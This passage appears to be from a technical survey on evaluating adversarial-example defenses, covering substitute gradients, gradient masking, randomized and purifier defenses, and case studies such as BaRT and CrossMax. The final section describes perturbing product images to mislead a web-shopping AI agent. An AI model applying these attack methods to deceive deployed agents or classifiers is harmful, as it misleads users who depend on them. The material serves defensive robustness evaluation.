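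Someone evaluating a defense already knows the preprocessor, so they have little reason to ignore it. More queries don't close the gap, because the attacks levelled off after about 10,000 queries and those that ignored the preprocessor never caught up with those that accounted for it. A similar gap appears with models that decide where to click on a screen. In *MissClick* (2026), JPEG compression or blurring that the attack hadn't allowed for lowered its success rate on one model from 75% to below 21%. The paper says this doesn't establish robustness against an attack optimized through the preprocessing.

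### Random answers

Random search also depends on detecting whether a change helped. Suppose the true class's lead varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.5. After 100 queries without real progress, the lowest lead seen will be about 1.25 below the true average by chance. A patch that lowers the average lead by 0.1 will then score below that minimum only about 1% of the time, and one that raises it by 0.1 will do so 0.4% of the time. The search nearly stops, and some of the changes it accepts make the attack worse. The attacker can reduce the problem by rescoring the current image at every step and averaging several draws for both it and the changed image.

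Bisection is fragile too, because one wrong label can make it discard the half of the line that contains the boundary. If each of the last ten labels has a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only 35% of the time. After an error, the attack may estimate the normal too far from the boundary, where nearly all labels agree.

Brendel and colleagues expected label-only attacks to cope better with randomness than other attacks do, and the evidence for this is mixed. Chen and colleagues used HopSkipJump against an MNIST defense that takes a majority vote over random points near the image. The attack succeeded on 82% of images within 2,000 queries at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. However, they had to loosen the bisection's tolerance, and voting makes labels fairly stable except close to the boundary. For systems that add noise without voting, Sitawarin and colleagues cite two studies in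 which small amounts of noise impeded every label-only attack then available.

Attackers can instead use their queries to train a copy of the defense. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, chose this approach partly because query attacks can do poorly against randomized defenses. They labeled training images with the defense's answers, trained a network on them, attacked that network with gradients, and tried the resulting adversarial examples on the defense. Seven of the nine defenses they tested this way improved on an undefended network by less than 25%, though this doesn't show how well the defenses resist random search.

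### What a failed search proves

A random search can fail solely because it proposes poor perturbations. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.0, Square Attack reduced an MNIST network's accuracy to 16.7%, while SignHunter, another gradient-free attack, left it at 95.9%. SignHunter considered only perturbations that change every pixel by the same amount, about 0.07, although an $\ell_2$ budget lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels.

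If Square Attack rejects 1,000 patches of the same size in a row on a deterministic model, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such patches would have lowered the correct class's lead. But two patches that each raise the lead can still fool the model together, so the search may be stuck far from an existing adversarial example. Andriushchenko and colleagues' convergence proof doesn't rule this out. It covers a variant of the attack on smooth functions with no perturbation budget, and guarantees only that the search reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, which could be a local optimum.

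As with SPSA, an evaluator can first test the search on cases where it should succeed, such as images for which another attack has already found adversarial examples. Even if the search succeeds on all of them, it could still miss kinds of adversarial examples that the other attack can't find.

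## When a substitute gradient makes a defense look robust

Suppose a defense swaps the two pixels of a two-pixel image before classification, and the gradient at the classifier's input is $(2, -1)$. The identity substitute passes this gradient back unchanged, so the attacker raises the first pixel and lowers the second. But because of the swap, the true gradient with respect to the original image is $(-1, 2)$. Each step of size $\alpha$ therefore lowers the loss by $3\alpha$, whereas a step along the signs of the true gradient would raise it by $3\alpha$.

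If the loss is linear, the identity attack never recovers. With a budget of 0.031, it stops at a corner where the loss is 0.093 lower than at the start, the lowest value within the budget. If the model misclassifies the image once the loss has risen by 0.05, an attack using the true gradient succeeds in two steps of 0.01, while the identity attack fails however long it runs. An evaluator relying on the identity attack would count the image as robust.

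A substitute gradient that points the wrong way is easy to notice because the real defense runs on every forward pass, so the attacker sees the loss fall when it should rise. The error is harder to notice when the substitute is right for some pixels and wrong for others, because the loss still rises, but more slowly than it could.

### Bias and variance

Averaging over a random defense's draws reduces a gradient's variance but not its bias, the error that remains in the average over all draws. Let $\bar g$ be that average for some substitute, $c$ the cosine of the angle between $\bar g$ and the true average gradient, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of one draw, summed over pixels. The mean of $m$ draws then has a cosine with the true gradient of about

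$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/(m\|\bar g\|^2)}}.$$

More draws bring the denominator closer to 1 but don't change $c$. Here are the results when $\sigma^2$ is 100 times $\|\bar g\|^2$:

| Draws | Exact gradient, $c = 1$ | Poor substitute, $c = 0.2$ | Pixel swap, $c = -0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.06 | −0.24 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.14 | −0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.19 | −0.76 |

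Averaging over more draws makes the attack on the pixel swap more consistently wrong. So if accuracy stops falling as an evaluator adds draws, the attack has converged, but possibly on a bad direction.

A defender can also remove the variance. In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) propose a purifier that searches near the input for an image that a denoising network can reconstruct accurately from noisy copies. They fix the noise samples in advance and assume the attacker knows them, so the attacker doesn't need EOT. But the attacker still has to differentiate through the search, and if they use a substitute gradient for the search, fixing the noise would not correct that gradient's bias.

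### Purifiers that are far from the identity

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows how several purifiers change one clean image. Blurring and JPEG compression leave it almost unchanged, while diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes. The paper therefore concludes that the identity is a reasonable substitute for blurring and JPEG compression but not for diffusion purifiers.

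The conclusion is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it because it shows the purifiers' outputs rather than their derivatives. A purifier that brightened every pixel by 0.2 would produce outputs visibly different from its inputs, but its derivative would be exactly the same as the identity's.

The paper's sensitivity maps are more informative. To make one, the researchers add random noise of plus or minus 16 brightness levels to every value of an image, purify the result, and compare it with the purified original. They repeat this with five noise patterns, averaging ten purifications each time. Each value then falls into one of three groups:

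- **Purified:** the output never moves by more than 2 levels.
- **Smoothed:** the output always moves in the same direction, although the noise pushed the input both ways.
- **Sensitive:** everything else.

If the purifier were the identity function, every value would be sensitive except some close to black or white. The stronger purifiers had more purified and smoothed values, where the output doesn't follow the input as the identity substitute assumes. The maps may still understate what an attacker can get through, because blurring partly cancels random noise but not a smooth perturbation.

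An experiment in the same paper separates bias from variance. The researchers attacked an ImageNet classifier behind a diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, using a budget of 4/255. They then tested the adversarial examples on the same classifier behind other purifiers. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

| Gradient through the three-step purifier | Draws per step | No purifier | Mean filter | JPEG | DiffPure | Average of nine targets |
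|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 5 | 88.8% | 77.6% | 54.2% | 15.8% | 52.1% |
| Backpropagated | 1 | 69.0% | 86.6% | 67.4% | 49.0% | 66.0% |
| Backpropagated | 5 | 87.6% | 94.2% | 82.2% | 63.6% | 80.4% |

Against DiffPure, an attack using one draw of the backpropagated gradient succeeded about three times as often as one using five draws with the identity approximation. The identity attack did as well as any on the undefended classifier, so it evidently found perturbations that fool the classifier but are removed by purification. The attacker never used the target purifiers' own gradients, so these figures understate what a white-box attack could do. They are consistent with the large drops in accuracy that exact gradients caused for DiffPure and GDMP.

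### The Barrage of Random Transforms

A trained substitute can be worse than the identity function. The best evidence comes from the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defense that Raff and colleagues proposed in 2019. BaRT picks several image transformations at random from a pool of 30, including noise, blurring, color changes, cropping and JPEG compression, and applies them in random order before classification. Raff and colleagues reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defenses. They attacked BaRT with BPDA because some of the transformations have no useful derivative, and they used a small neural network to imitate each transformation.

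*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, by Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, repeats this evaluation with different gradients. The three researchers had to rebuild the defense, with help from Raff and colleagues, who could not release their code or model. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with 40 steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

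| Gradient | 26 transformations | The 21 differentiable ones only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained networks, identity for a few transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for all | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, trained networks elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact for all | – | 26.1% |

The attacks in the last column differ only in the gradient they use, so at least 39 points of the 65.3% came from the trained substitutes. The five non-differentiable transformations also seem to have added no robustness, since accuracy was no higher with them than without them, even though the attacker had only approximate gradients for them.

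The researchers suggest four reasons why the trained networks did so badly:

1. **Short reach.** Each network has six convolutional layers, so an output pixel can depend only on input pixels at most 11 positions away. If a crop removes a tenth of a 224-pixel image on each side and enlarges the rest, the new corner pixel comes from 22 rows and 22 columns away. The network can't reproduce that.
2. **Poor training.** The networks may not have reached the best approximation that their design allows.
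3. **Unfamiliar inputs.** The networks learned from untransformed images, but during an attack most of them receive images that other transformations have already altered.
4. **Chaining.** The gradient passes through several substitutes in a row, so one bad substitute can spoil it. Even moderate errors add up: if five substitutes each have a cosine of 0.7 with the right direction and their errors are unrelated, the result has a cosine of about $0.7^5 = 0.17$.

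They did not test these reasons separately. Whatever the cause, they recommend that defenses of this kind use only differentiable transformations, so that evaluators can measure their robustness reliably.

Exact gradients alone were not enough to break a stronger version of the defense. The researchers used an automatic search to tune a set of differentiable transformations for robustness, then attacked it with exact gradients throughout. Accuracy on Imagenette was 70.8% under standard EOT and 85.5% under AutoAttack with ten draws, partly because AutoAttack's attacks usually stop at the first misclassified draw. The researchers' own attack reduced accuracy to 6.3%, compared with 37.1% for an ordinary adversarially trained network.

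Their attack applied the margin loss to averaged logits and used an optimizer that combines several running averages of past gradients. The classifier was a residual network, in which each block adds its output to a copy of its input, and the attack also changed the backward pass to halve the gradient through the blocks relative to the copies. Accuracy fell only to 23% with the optimizer but without the new loss, and only to 51% with the new loss and altered backward pass but without any running averages.

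Halving part of the gradient deliberately introduces bias, but it helped because the altered gradients were more consistent across draws. If the change lowers $c$ in the formula above from 1 to 0.9 but halves the relative variance from 100 to 50, the cosine with ten draws rises from 0.30 to 0.37. An exact gradient is therefore not always the best one for attacking a random defense.

### A derivative that follows the wrong neighbors

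Exact derivatives can mislead even without randomness. Athalye and colleagues describe a case in their 2018 survey of defenses. The detector in question uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how quickly the number of neighboring data points grows with distance. If $r_i$ is the distance from an image to its $i$-th nearest neighbor, measured in the network's internal representation, the estimate from $k$ neighbors is

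$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_k)}.$$

Adversarial examples tend to have a high LID, so an attacker wants to lower it. The LID formula has a derivative almost everywhere, but that derivative doesn't account for changes in which $k$ images are nearest.

When $k = 2$, the estimate simplifies to $2/\log(r_2/r_1)$. In a one-dimensional example of this case, the attacked image starts at 0 and can move up to 0.20 in either direction. The data points are at −0.30, −0.42 and 0.40.

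| Position | Two nearest distances | LID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30, 0.40 | 6.95 |
| −0.20 | 0.10, 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.05 | 0.35, 0.35 | Infinite |
| 0.20 | 0.20, 0.50 | 2.18 |

At the start, the derivative points left, towards the nearest point and away from the second nearest. If the neighbors stayed the same, moving 0.20 to the left would lower LID to 1.12. But the point at −0.42 becomes the second-nearest neighbor after a move of 0.01, so LID ends at 2.54. Moving right would have given 2.18, but a gradient attack won't move that way because LID first rises to infinity. If the detector rejects anything above 2.4, the attack fails although a solution exists.

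Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking only the classifier until it was very confident in a wrong label. They found that the detector could not reliably flag the resulting images.

### Spiking networks

Spiking neural networks have no useful exact gradient, so their measured robustness always depends on a substitute. Each unit adds up its inputs over time in a quantity called the membrane potential. It sends a spike, with value 1, when the potential exceeds a threshold, and otherwise outputs 0. Training replaces the derivative of this jump with a smooth bump, called a surrogate gradient, and attackers usually reuse it. One common choice is a triangle,

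$$h(u) = \frac{1}{\gamma^2}\max(\gamma - |u|,\, 0),$$

where $u$ is the potential minus the threshold and $\gamma$ sets the width. Units more than $\gamma$ from the threshold pass no gradient back.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MPD-SGR*, propose a training method that makes this gradient smaller. They assume that the potentials in a layer follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ relative to the threshold, and penalize the share that falls inside the triangle,

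$$\Omega = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu+\gamma}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{\mu-\gamma}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = \gamma = 1$, moving the mean from 0 to −1.5 lowers this share from 68% to 30%.

Such a change can make the network more robust, because a small perturbation is less likely to push a potential across a more distant threshold. It also removes some of the gradient the attack uses. A unit at −1.5 passes no gradient back when $\gamma = 1$, although a perturbation that raises its potential by 2 would make it spike. An attacker who sets $\gamma = 3$ gets a gradient from 93% of the units instead of 30%, without changing the network's predictions.

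The results leave room for both effects. Without adversarial training, Jiang and colleagues report these accuracies, compared with the best earlier method for each attack:

| Dataset | FGSM, earlier | FGSM, new | PGD, earlier | PGD, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.7% | 47.6% | 8.6% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.2% | 34.5% | 8.0% | 9.0% |

On CIFAR-100, the gain of 18 points under the single-step attack shrinks to one point under PGD. Much of the single-step gain may therefore come from a less useful gradient at the clean image. The CIFAR-10 gain holds up better under PGD. An evaluator could test how much of it is real by attacking the trained network with surrogates of several widths and shapes and counting an image as robust only if all the attacks fail.

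### Errors in the code

A substitute that works in theory can fail because of a small programming error. Without `.detach()` in the one-line PyTorch version of BPDA, `z = x + (g(x) - x).detach()`, the two copies of `x` cancel and the backward pass uses the derivative of `g` itself. The predictions are the same and PyTorch gives no warning, but if `g` is a rounding step, PGD never moves from its starting point.

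*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examines SABRE, a defense published at a major security conference. Its original evaluation showed clear signs of gradient masking. Carlini traced them to a bug in the evaluation code, and correcting one line reduced robust accuracy to 0%. SABRE's designers responded by adding a new component, but that version contained a second bug, and changing one more line removed the claimed benefit. After the designers modified the defense again, Carlini disabled a single line during the attack and accuracy returned to 0%.

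### A defense tested only with the identity

Despite these results, some researchers test purifiers only with the identity substitute. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) presents a defense for detectors that distinguish real from synthetic speech. The defense first purifies a recording lightly and measures how much the detector's "real speech" score drops. If the drop exceeds a threshold, the defense purifies the original recording strongly and classifies the result. Otherwise it classifies the original.

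Kayhan and Yan's adaptive attack replaces this whole pipeline, including both purifications and the decision between them, with the identity on the backward pass. It runs 20 steps of PGD and averages over eight draws per step. They did not try exact gradients because backpropagating through the diffusion process is computationally demanding. They report the equal error rate (lower is better for the defender), which is the error rate at the setting where the detector misses fakes as often as it rejects real speech.

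| Defense | AASIST detector | RawGAT-ST detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 23.3% |
| Rounding the signal | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Band-pass filter | 23.3% | 14.2% |
| DiffPure | 26.7% | 14.2% |
| Kayhan and Yan's defense | 25.0% | 13.3% |

With the identity, nothing in the gradient directly keeps the score drop small. When a recording passes the first check, following the gradient only raises the detector's score for it, which often makes the drop larger. Even so, the defense flagged only about a third of the attacked recordings, compared with over 90% when attacks ignored the defense. An attack that also tried to keep the drop small would probably evade the defense more often.

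Such an attack needs only the gradient of the light purification. The reported running times imply that this purification takes 40 denoising steps for AASIST and 60 for RawGAT-ST, fewer than the 100 DiffPure steps that other researchers have differentiated through exactly. Kayhan and Yan caution that more attack steps or draws might raise the error rates, but neither would correct the bias from using the identity's gradient as a substitute.

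The comparison with other defenses has the same problem and can't establish which defense is strongest. Kayhan and Yan also used the identity for the filters, although a filter is linear and its exact gradient is easy to compute. If a filter delays the signal by 8 samples at 16,000 samples per second, it turns a 1,000 Hz tone upside down, and the identity pushes that tone in the wrong direction, as in the pixel swap. The test also used only 120 fake recordings, so a rate near 25% has a sampling error of about 8 percentage points in either direction.

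### Exact gradients that win and exact gradients that fail

A substitute is not always the right choice, even for a complicated preprocessor. *Keep It Real*, by Räber, Aczel and colleagues, tests several image compressors in front of an ImageNet classifier, using exact gradients, the identity, and a U-Net trained to imitate the compressor. (A U-Net is a network that processes an image at several resolutions, so it can combine information from distant pixels.) These are the accuracies after ten steps of PGD:

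| Compressor | Clean | Exact, 4/255 | Identity, 4/255 | U-Net, 4/255 | Exact, 8/255 | U-Net, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 16.3% | 39.4% | 29.0% | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% | 23.9% | 26.6% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 16.4% | 40.0% | 18.0% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
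| JPEG | 70.3% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

All the defenses except JPEG are neural networks, and JPEG's "exact" gradient comes from a smooth approximation. For HiFiC and both versions of CRDR, the exact gradient produced stronger attacks than either substitute at both budgets. An evaluation that used only the identity substitute would have reported 44.7% robust accuracy for HiFiC instead of 11.8%.

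For Hyperprior, both substitutes broke the defense, but the exact gradient contained almost no useful information. Räber and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the exact gradient with a random vector, which hardly changed accuracy under 400 steps of PGD. For ELIC, the better choice depended on the budget.

The U-Net always beat the identity here, unlike the trained networks in the BaRT evaluation, which always did worse than the identity. This fits two of the proposed explanations for the BaRT results, because the U-Net has a much longer reach than those networks and this attack uses one substitute instead of a chain. The comparison doesn't prove either explanation, since the two evaluations differ in many other ways.

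### Whether realistic compression resists attack

Räber and colleagues use these results to argue that some compressors are robust for a reason other than gradient masking. Compression discards detail, and a realistic compressor fills the gaps with plausible new detail, such as leaf texture on a tree, instead of leaving a blur. They propose that this keeps images similar to those the classifier was trained on and covers up the attacker's changes. CRDR lets the user adjust realism within a single network, so it gives the cleanest test. These are its accuracies at 4/255:

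| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

At 400 steps, the high-realism version kept about 31% of its clean accuracy, compared with 17% for the low-realism version, so higher clean accuracy does not fully explain its advantage. The exact gradient also produced a stronger attack than the identity or the U-Net, and accuracy fell to 1.3% when the budget rose to 16/255, as it should if the gradient is useful.

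Räber and colleagues also measured how much the loss varies around attacked images. The standard deviation was 0.054 for the classifier alone, 0.334 with low-realism CRDR and 0.316 with high-realism CRDR. The two CRDR values are close, which supports their claim that realism doesn't increase gradient masking. But the loss varies about six times as much with either version as without CRDR, so some of the measured robustness could still come from masking that both versions share.

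At 8/255, gradients from CRDR at another realism setting also outperformed the exact gradient against the high-realism version, lowering accuracy from 23.9% to 21.2%. At 16/255, the U-Net's gradients sometimes outperformed the exact gradient too. All of these attacks used PGD, and nearly all maximized cross-entropy. Räber and colleagues did not report a gradient-free attack on the complete defense in these comparisons.

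The number of attack steps also affects how strong the defense looks. The paper calls CRDR's 35.9% accuracy comparable to the 42.2% of Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier, but the CRDR figure comes from a ten-step attack, and a 400-step attack cut CRDR's accuracy almost in half. Putting CRDR in front of 11 adversarially trained networks lowered the accuracy of every one. Realism probably makes a compressor harder to attack, but the evidence that it adds much robustness is weak.

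### Testing the gradient itself

An evaluator can check a substitute directly by measuring whether the real loss changes as the substitute predicts. For a gradient estimate $\hat g$ with signs $s$, the ratio of the measured change to the predicted one is

$$\rho = \frac{L(x+\alpha s) - L(x-\alpha s)}{2\alpha\; \hat g \cdot s}.$$

Both losses come from the complete defended model, with the same random draws if the defense is random. The distance $\alpha$ should be about as large as the attack's total movement, because a rounding step's output may not change over a shorter distance. A ratio near 1 means the substitute predicts the change well, a ratio near 0 means it predicts almost nothing, and a negative ratio means it points the wrong way. In the pixel swap, $\rho = -1$.

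A better direction may exist even when the ratio is positive. To check for one, the evaluator has to compare gradients while keeping the loss, budget, steps and draws the same, as in the BaRT experiment. A gradient also has to produce a better result than a random vector, which Hyperprior's gradient did not.

A failed attack more likely reflects real resistance when the exact gradient works better than its substitutes, predicts the real change in loss, and still fails with more steps, more random draws and a different loss. A gradient-free attack that breaks similar undefended models must also fail on the same images. High-realism CRDR meets only the first condition so far, since the exact gradient beats its substitutes at 4/255. A long attack with the margin loss and a gradient-free attack with enough queries would show how much of its remaining 19% comes from real resistance.

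## Combining the techniques against a whole defense

Many defenses combine several obstacles, such as random preprocessing, a rounding step and a vote among networks. An attack can fail because it handles just one of them badly, so the evaluator has to examine each component and then test the combined attack on the complete defense.

### Assembling the attack

1. Run the defense, confirm that it reaches its published clean accuracy, and list every operation between the input and the final label, including any detector that can reject the input.
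2. Find a gradient for each component. Differentiate exactly where possible, with checkpointing if memory runs out, and use BPDA for operations without a useful derivative.
3. If the defense is random, average the gradient over fresh draws at each step.
4. Compute the loss from the logits, so that a confident model still gives a gradient. If there is a detector, the attack also has to get past it.
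5. Start from several random points, and add steps and draws until accuracy stops falling.
6. Run a gradient-free attack on the complete defense. If it succeeds where the gradient attack failed, go back to step 2 and look for the component with the bad gradient.
7. For each input, keep the strongest adversarial example that any of the attacks found.

If the defense is randomized, an altered image can succeed in the last step because of one lucky draw. The evaluator should therefore choose the strongest version of the image using one set of random draws and score it on another.

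### Why simpler attacks often work better

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, nearly all of which had already been tested against an attack designed for them. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense, without considering how to adapt it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They read each paper for reasons the defense might still be vulnerable, studied the source code, and wrote a loss on which gradient descent could succeed. When an attack failed, they revised the loss based on what they had learned. They stayed close to plain gradient descent and added complexity only when simpler attacks failed.

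An attack can succeed by targeting only part of a defense. One of the thirteen defenses passes an image through several random encoder-decoder networks, computes four loss terms for each class, combines them into a score, and rejects images with unusual scores. Its designers attacked all these parts together and failed, even with large perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms strongly influenced the scores, and attacking that term alone usually fooled the classifier. To avoid rejection, they made the adversarial image's class scores match those of a clean image from another class. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 1% with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

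Adding terms to a loss can weaken an attack because a term that barely affects the final score can still dominate the gradient if it fluctuates rapidly. The sum of the terms can also be higher for an image that fails than for one that succeeds. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the classifier's margin and the detector's score are both positive. An image with values of −1 and 6 fails but has a sum of 5, while an image with values of 2 and 2 succeeds and has a sum of 4. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. In this example, the smaller of the two values is a consistent loss because it is positive exactly when the attack succeeds.

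Tramèr and colleagues recommend that even a simplified attack include every component of the defense if at all possible, especially the preprocessing, and leave out additional loss terms unless it needs them.

Their results support this advice but don't prove it, because their simpler attacks often differed from the original ones in other ways too, such as the number of steps. They also picked the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so we can't use their success against all thirteen to estimate what share of published defenses would fail.

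### "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

A defense that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024 needed most of the steps above. It stacks copies of the image at several resolutions, with random noise, shifts and color changes, and attaches a small classifier to several layers of the network. An operation called CrossMax then combines the logits from these layers:

1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits.
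2. For each class, subtract the highest remaining value across the layers.
3. For each class, output the $k$-th highest value across the layers. The released code uses $k = 3$.

Here is an example with three layers, two classes and $k = 2$:

| Layer | Cat | Dog | Cat, after subtraction | Dog, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | −8 | 0 |

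The second subtraction changes nothing here because the highest value for each class is already 0. CrossMax outputs 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so the answer is cat. Averaging the original logits would instead give 3.3 for cat and 4.3 for dog, because one confident layer would outweigh the other two.

It also discards most of the gradient. Small changes to the logits leave the cat output at 0, and the dog output depends only on layer 1, so the attacker gets no gradient from the other layers. A different random draw may change which layer provides the gradient.

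Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defense with AutoAttack and reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. They also ran a targeted attack from a blank image with no limit on the perturbation size, and it produced recognizable features of the target class. This also happens with many robust networks, so the result suggested that the defense's gradients were useful.

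In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) began by plotting the loss around an image, along one direction that led to an adversarial example and another perpendicular to it. The surface was full of spikes. When they fixed the random draws, it became much smoother, so randomness had caused most of the spikes. They conclude in the plot's caption that the model itself adds no instability, but in the text they mention a significant local minimum that remained. Averaging the loss over many draws smoothed the surface on a large scale but left small spikes.

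They also checked the original attack on a problem with a known answer. They retrained the network's last layer so that every test image had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack. It found one only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real defense were weak evidence that the defense was robust.

They then built a stronger attack in stages. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images with perturbations of up to 8/255, averaged over ten runs. They trained the networks themselves using the released code.

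| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Also replace CrossMax with the mean | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also average gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also tune steps and draws, and use the margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax with a mean had the largest single effect on CIFAR-10, at 21 points. The attacker used the mean on both the forward and backward passes to compute adversarial examples, then tested them on the real defense. The attack on EMPIR had similarly replaced the vote with an average. If CrossMax had provided real robustness, examples made without it should have failed against the complete defense.

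The order of the stages affects how important each one looks. Averaging over draws gained only five points on CIFAR-10, but 500 steps of PGD already average over many draws. The last row combines three changes, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

A second attack used APGD with 100 draws per step, starting at three times the allowed perturbation budget and gradually reducing it to the allowed level. It lowered accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. Counting an image as broken if either attack succeeded lowered accuracy only to 10.9% and 13.6%, so the two attacks failed on mostly the same images. With 100 images, the sampling error is about 6 points in either direction, far less than the 51-point drop on CIFAR-10.

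The first version of this evaluation had a bug. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's result instead of the original image, so after $k$ stages a pixel could have moved by up to $k \times 8/255$. Fort found the error, which had allowed perturbations ten times too large.

A bad search direction can only make a defense look too robust, but a mistake in checking the budget can make it look too weak. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images to disk and score them with a separate program that uses the original defense and data.

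### A smooth component that blocks gradients

An attack that differentiates every component exactly can fail even when no component is random or discrete. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier. The denoiser adds the image to the output of its convolutional layers through a skip connection, which normally helps gradients pass through a network. They froze the classifier and adversarially trained the denoiser for at most one pass over the data, with a learning rate of around $10^{-6}$, which hardly changed clean accuracy.

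They also built randomized ensembles, which pick one of three models at random for each query. These are the accuracies of 18-layer networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255:

| Model | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | PGD with finite differences | BPDA with the identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91% | 0% | 1% | 3% | – |
| One network with a denoiser | 91% | 88% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
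| Random choice of three networks | 92% | 2% | 76% | 66% | – |
| Random choice of three, with denoisers | 91% | 89% | 74% | 64% | 3% |

PGD ran for 50 steps from five starting points and barely affected the single network with a denoiser. AutoAttack's gradient attacks, APGD and FAB, left accuracy at 75%. Treating the denoiser as the identity reduced accuracy to zero in only ten steps per start. Adversarial examples made for the bare classifier also worked on similar defended models.

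The denoiser probably masks gradients the way a fine ripple does. It computes $x + r(x)$, so its Jacobian is $I + J_r(x)$. The correction $r(x)$ can be tiny while its slope $J_r(x)$ is large, in which case the exact gradient comes mostly from the ripple. Adversarial training may have encouraged this, because a denoiser can lower the training loss by making the training attack's gradient less useful, without changing the images much.

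The denoiser stopped PGD but not Square Attack, while the random choice of networks stopped Square Attack but not PGD. A defense that combined them resisted both attacks, and even using AutoAttack with averaged gradients alongside Square Attack left accuracy at 70%. An evaluator who relied on a gradient-free attack to reveal gradient masking would have missed it.

The gap was even wider when the classifiers were adversarially trained with a small budget of 2/255. The randomized ensemble then kept 90.8% accuracy under the same AutoAttack combination, but only 18.2% when the attack ignored the denoisers.

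AutoAttack's standard settings add to the problem. When it detects a randomized defense, it prints an easily missed warning that suggests using the version for randomized models, which contains only gradient attacks. A model can also be random by accident, if someone leaves it in training mode and dropout keeps switching off random units.

Randomness protected the models much less without the denoisers. Boytsov and colleagues built ensembles from three adversarially trained networks with different architectures. Accuracy was about 65% under plain PGD, but between 29% and 47% under AutoAttack with averaged gradients, slightly less than the individual networks' average accuracy under PGD. An attacker with the weights could also run all three networks on every query and average their outputs exactly, which would remove the defense's randomness for Square Attack as well.

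On ImageNet, a vision transformer with a denoiser kept 21% accuracy under Square Attack and 62% under finite differences. Without the denoiser, it kept 18% and 60%, respectively. The gradient-free attacks were too weak for images of that size, which is apparent only from testing the undefended model.

Given these results, the evaluator should also try the identity on the backward pass for any component whose output is close to its input, even when that component has an exact derivative.

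### Checking that the attack has finished

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested diffusion purifiers for AI agents that read web pages as images. The agent picks the product the user asked for from a shop page with five products. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255 to make the agent pick it instead.

The purifier G@0.2 adds one fixed level of noise to the whole page and removes it in two steps. Another purifier, DC-4, takes four steps and uses more noise in the regions the agent's vision network responds to most. When the attacker did not know about the purifier, the agent chose correctly on 85.0% of 60 pages with G@0.2 and 87.5% with DC-4. An attack with exact gradients through the purifier, using checkpointing and two random draws per step, lowered these figures to 50.8% and 57.5%. For each page, only the most damaging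 of several perturbations was counted.

This attack ran for 60 steps. To check whether it had converged, Lin and colleagues continued it to 180 steps on 20 pages, with smaller steps towards the end, and also ran APGD once for 100 steps.

| Purifier | After 60 steps | After 180 steps and the APGD run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 97.5% | 95.0% | −2.5 points |
| G@0.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | −15.0 points |

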